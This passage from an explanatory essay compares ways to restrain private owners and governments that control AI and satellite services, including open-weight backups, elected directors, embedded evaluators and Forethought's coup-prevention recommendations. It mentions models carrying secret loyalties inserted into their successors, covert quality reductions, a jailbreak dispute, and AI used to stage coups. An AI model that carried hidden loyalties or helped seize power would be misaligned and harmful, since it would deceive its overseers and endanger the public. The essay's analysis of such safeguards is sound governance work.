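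An AI backup is easier to get than a backup satellite constellation. The main costs of running an open-weight model are hardware and staff, because the developer has already paid for the training. A ministry with such a model installed could have kept working when the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline in June.

Governments can also develop their own models. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. A national model may be weaker than the best American ones, and matching them could require a government to spend a great deal duplicating companies' work. But a backup only has to be good enough to keep important services running. Open-weight models pose a different risk, since criminals can use them too and no developer can withdraw a dangerous one. That is a strong reason to keep some capabilities out of these models,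 though a ministry doesn't need those capabilities to translate documents or analyse reports.

### Changes inside the company

Alina Utrata thinks stronger government supervision may not be enough, because governments can use companies for their own purposes. In her Verfassungsblog article, she argues that corporations are political institutions and should become more democratic, so that chief executives can no longer rule them like small monarchies.

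Utrata's proposal leaves open who would vote. If only SpaceX's employees chose its directors, Ukrainian soldiers would have no say in decisions that could kill them. If every customer had a vote, Starlink's millions of household subscribers could outvote any army that relies on the service. Utrata recognises the difficulty and warns against an "imperial corporate democracy".

Elected directors could set rules in advance, such as requiring two senior people to approve any wartime restriction or allowing staff to take a disputed order to the board. Either rule could have slowed the reported Kherson shutdown. But SpaceX's other shareholders cannot impose such a change while Musk controls the votes, so it would require a law or his consent.

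Some AI developers already limit their owners' power. In 2023 Anthropic announced a trust that would eventually choose most of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Schneier and Sanders doubt that these arrangements make the companies put their missions ahead of profit. OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 showed that a board with formal power may not be able to use it against a popular chief executive. Neither arrangement gives customers a vote or a way to appeal when they lose access.

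In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and the Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators inside a company could detect problems that its customers cannot. With access to the training data, they could look for a hidden loyalty that tests of the finished model might miss. They could also check whether customers were getting the model the company had tested, which would help expose an undisclosed reduction in quality. In June 2026, independent evaluators might have settled the argument between Anthropic and the government over how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was.

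Evaluators would have less effect on decisions about access unless the companies also let them review refusals. The companies' pledges are voluntary, and evaluators who can be removed for embarrassing a company have a reason to be cautious. A law could protect them by fixing their terms and letting them publish serious findings without permission. It would then need to place similar limits on the government's power to dismiss them.

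### Forethought's recommendations

Forethought designed its recommendations to prevent coups, but several would also limit ordinary abuses of private control. Developers would write rules that make their models obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Models used for AI research would also refuse to insert secret loyalties into their successors. Several independent groups would test whether the rules worked, and auditors would examine each model, its training data and its training code.

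The security measures would apply to the company's own leaders. No senior executive should be able to take a copy of a powerful model with its safeguards removed, and several independent organisations should have access to its most advanced capabilities. A similar rule at SpaceX would prevent one executive from single-handedly changing an army's satellite service.

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several providers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. With more suppliers in January 2026, the Pentagon would have had less reason to fear losing Claude. But using several suppliers does not remove the danger of a coup, because a small part of an army can be enough to carry one out. One company that supplied a third of an army's robots might still succeed if the rest did not resist, so the other systems would need to be able to detect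 and stop an illegal operation.

Forethought recommends against merging AI development into one central project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. This is the recommendation that conflicts most with nationalisation. Under a single public project, fewer outsiders would have comparable models they could use to check the government. If a merger became necessary, Forethought would want safeguards against a coup built in from the start.

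A president or chief executive could try to remove all these protections before seizing power. Forethought acknowledges this risk but argues that one leader could not remove some of them, such as government oversight and terms of service built into the technology. Others would at least make an attempt more visible. The Pentagon would probably dislike built-in terms, because it feared that a supplier's rules might stop a lawful operation. The rules would therefore have to be narrow, and the military would need to test them before relying on the model.

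The table compares the proposals by whether they would restrain a company's owner and its home government.

| Proposal | Guards against the owner? | Guards against the home government? |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Yes | No, it gives the government direct control |
| Stricter contract with the home government | Yes, if the government enforces it | No |
| Notices and logs sent directly to the user | Yes | Partly, by making a secret order harder to hide |
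| Duty to serve on equal terms | Yes | Only if courts can enforce it against the government |
| Second supplier from the same country | Yes | No |
| The user's own network or stored AI model | Yes | Yes |
| Elected directors | Yes | Partly, if they can refuse an informal request |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, by exposing hidden changes | Partly, by testing its safety claims |
| Forethought's recommendations | Yes | Yes, if they are in force before a leader tries to remove them |
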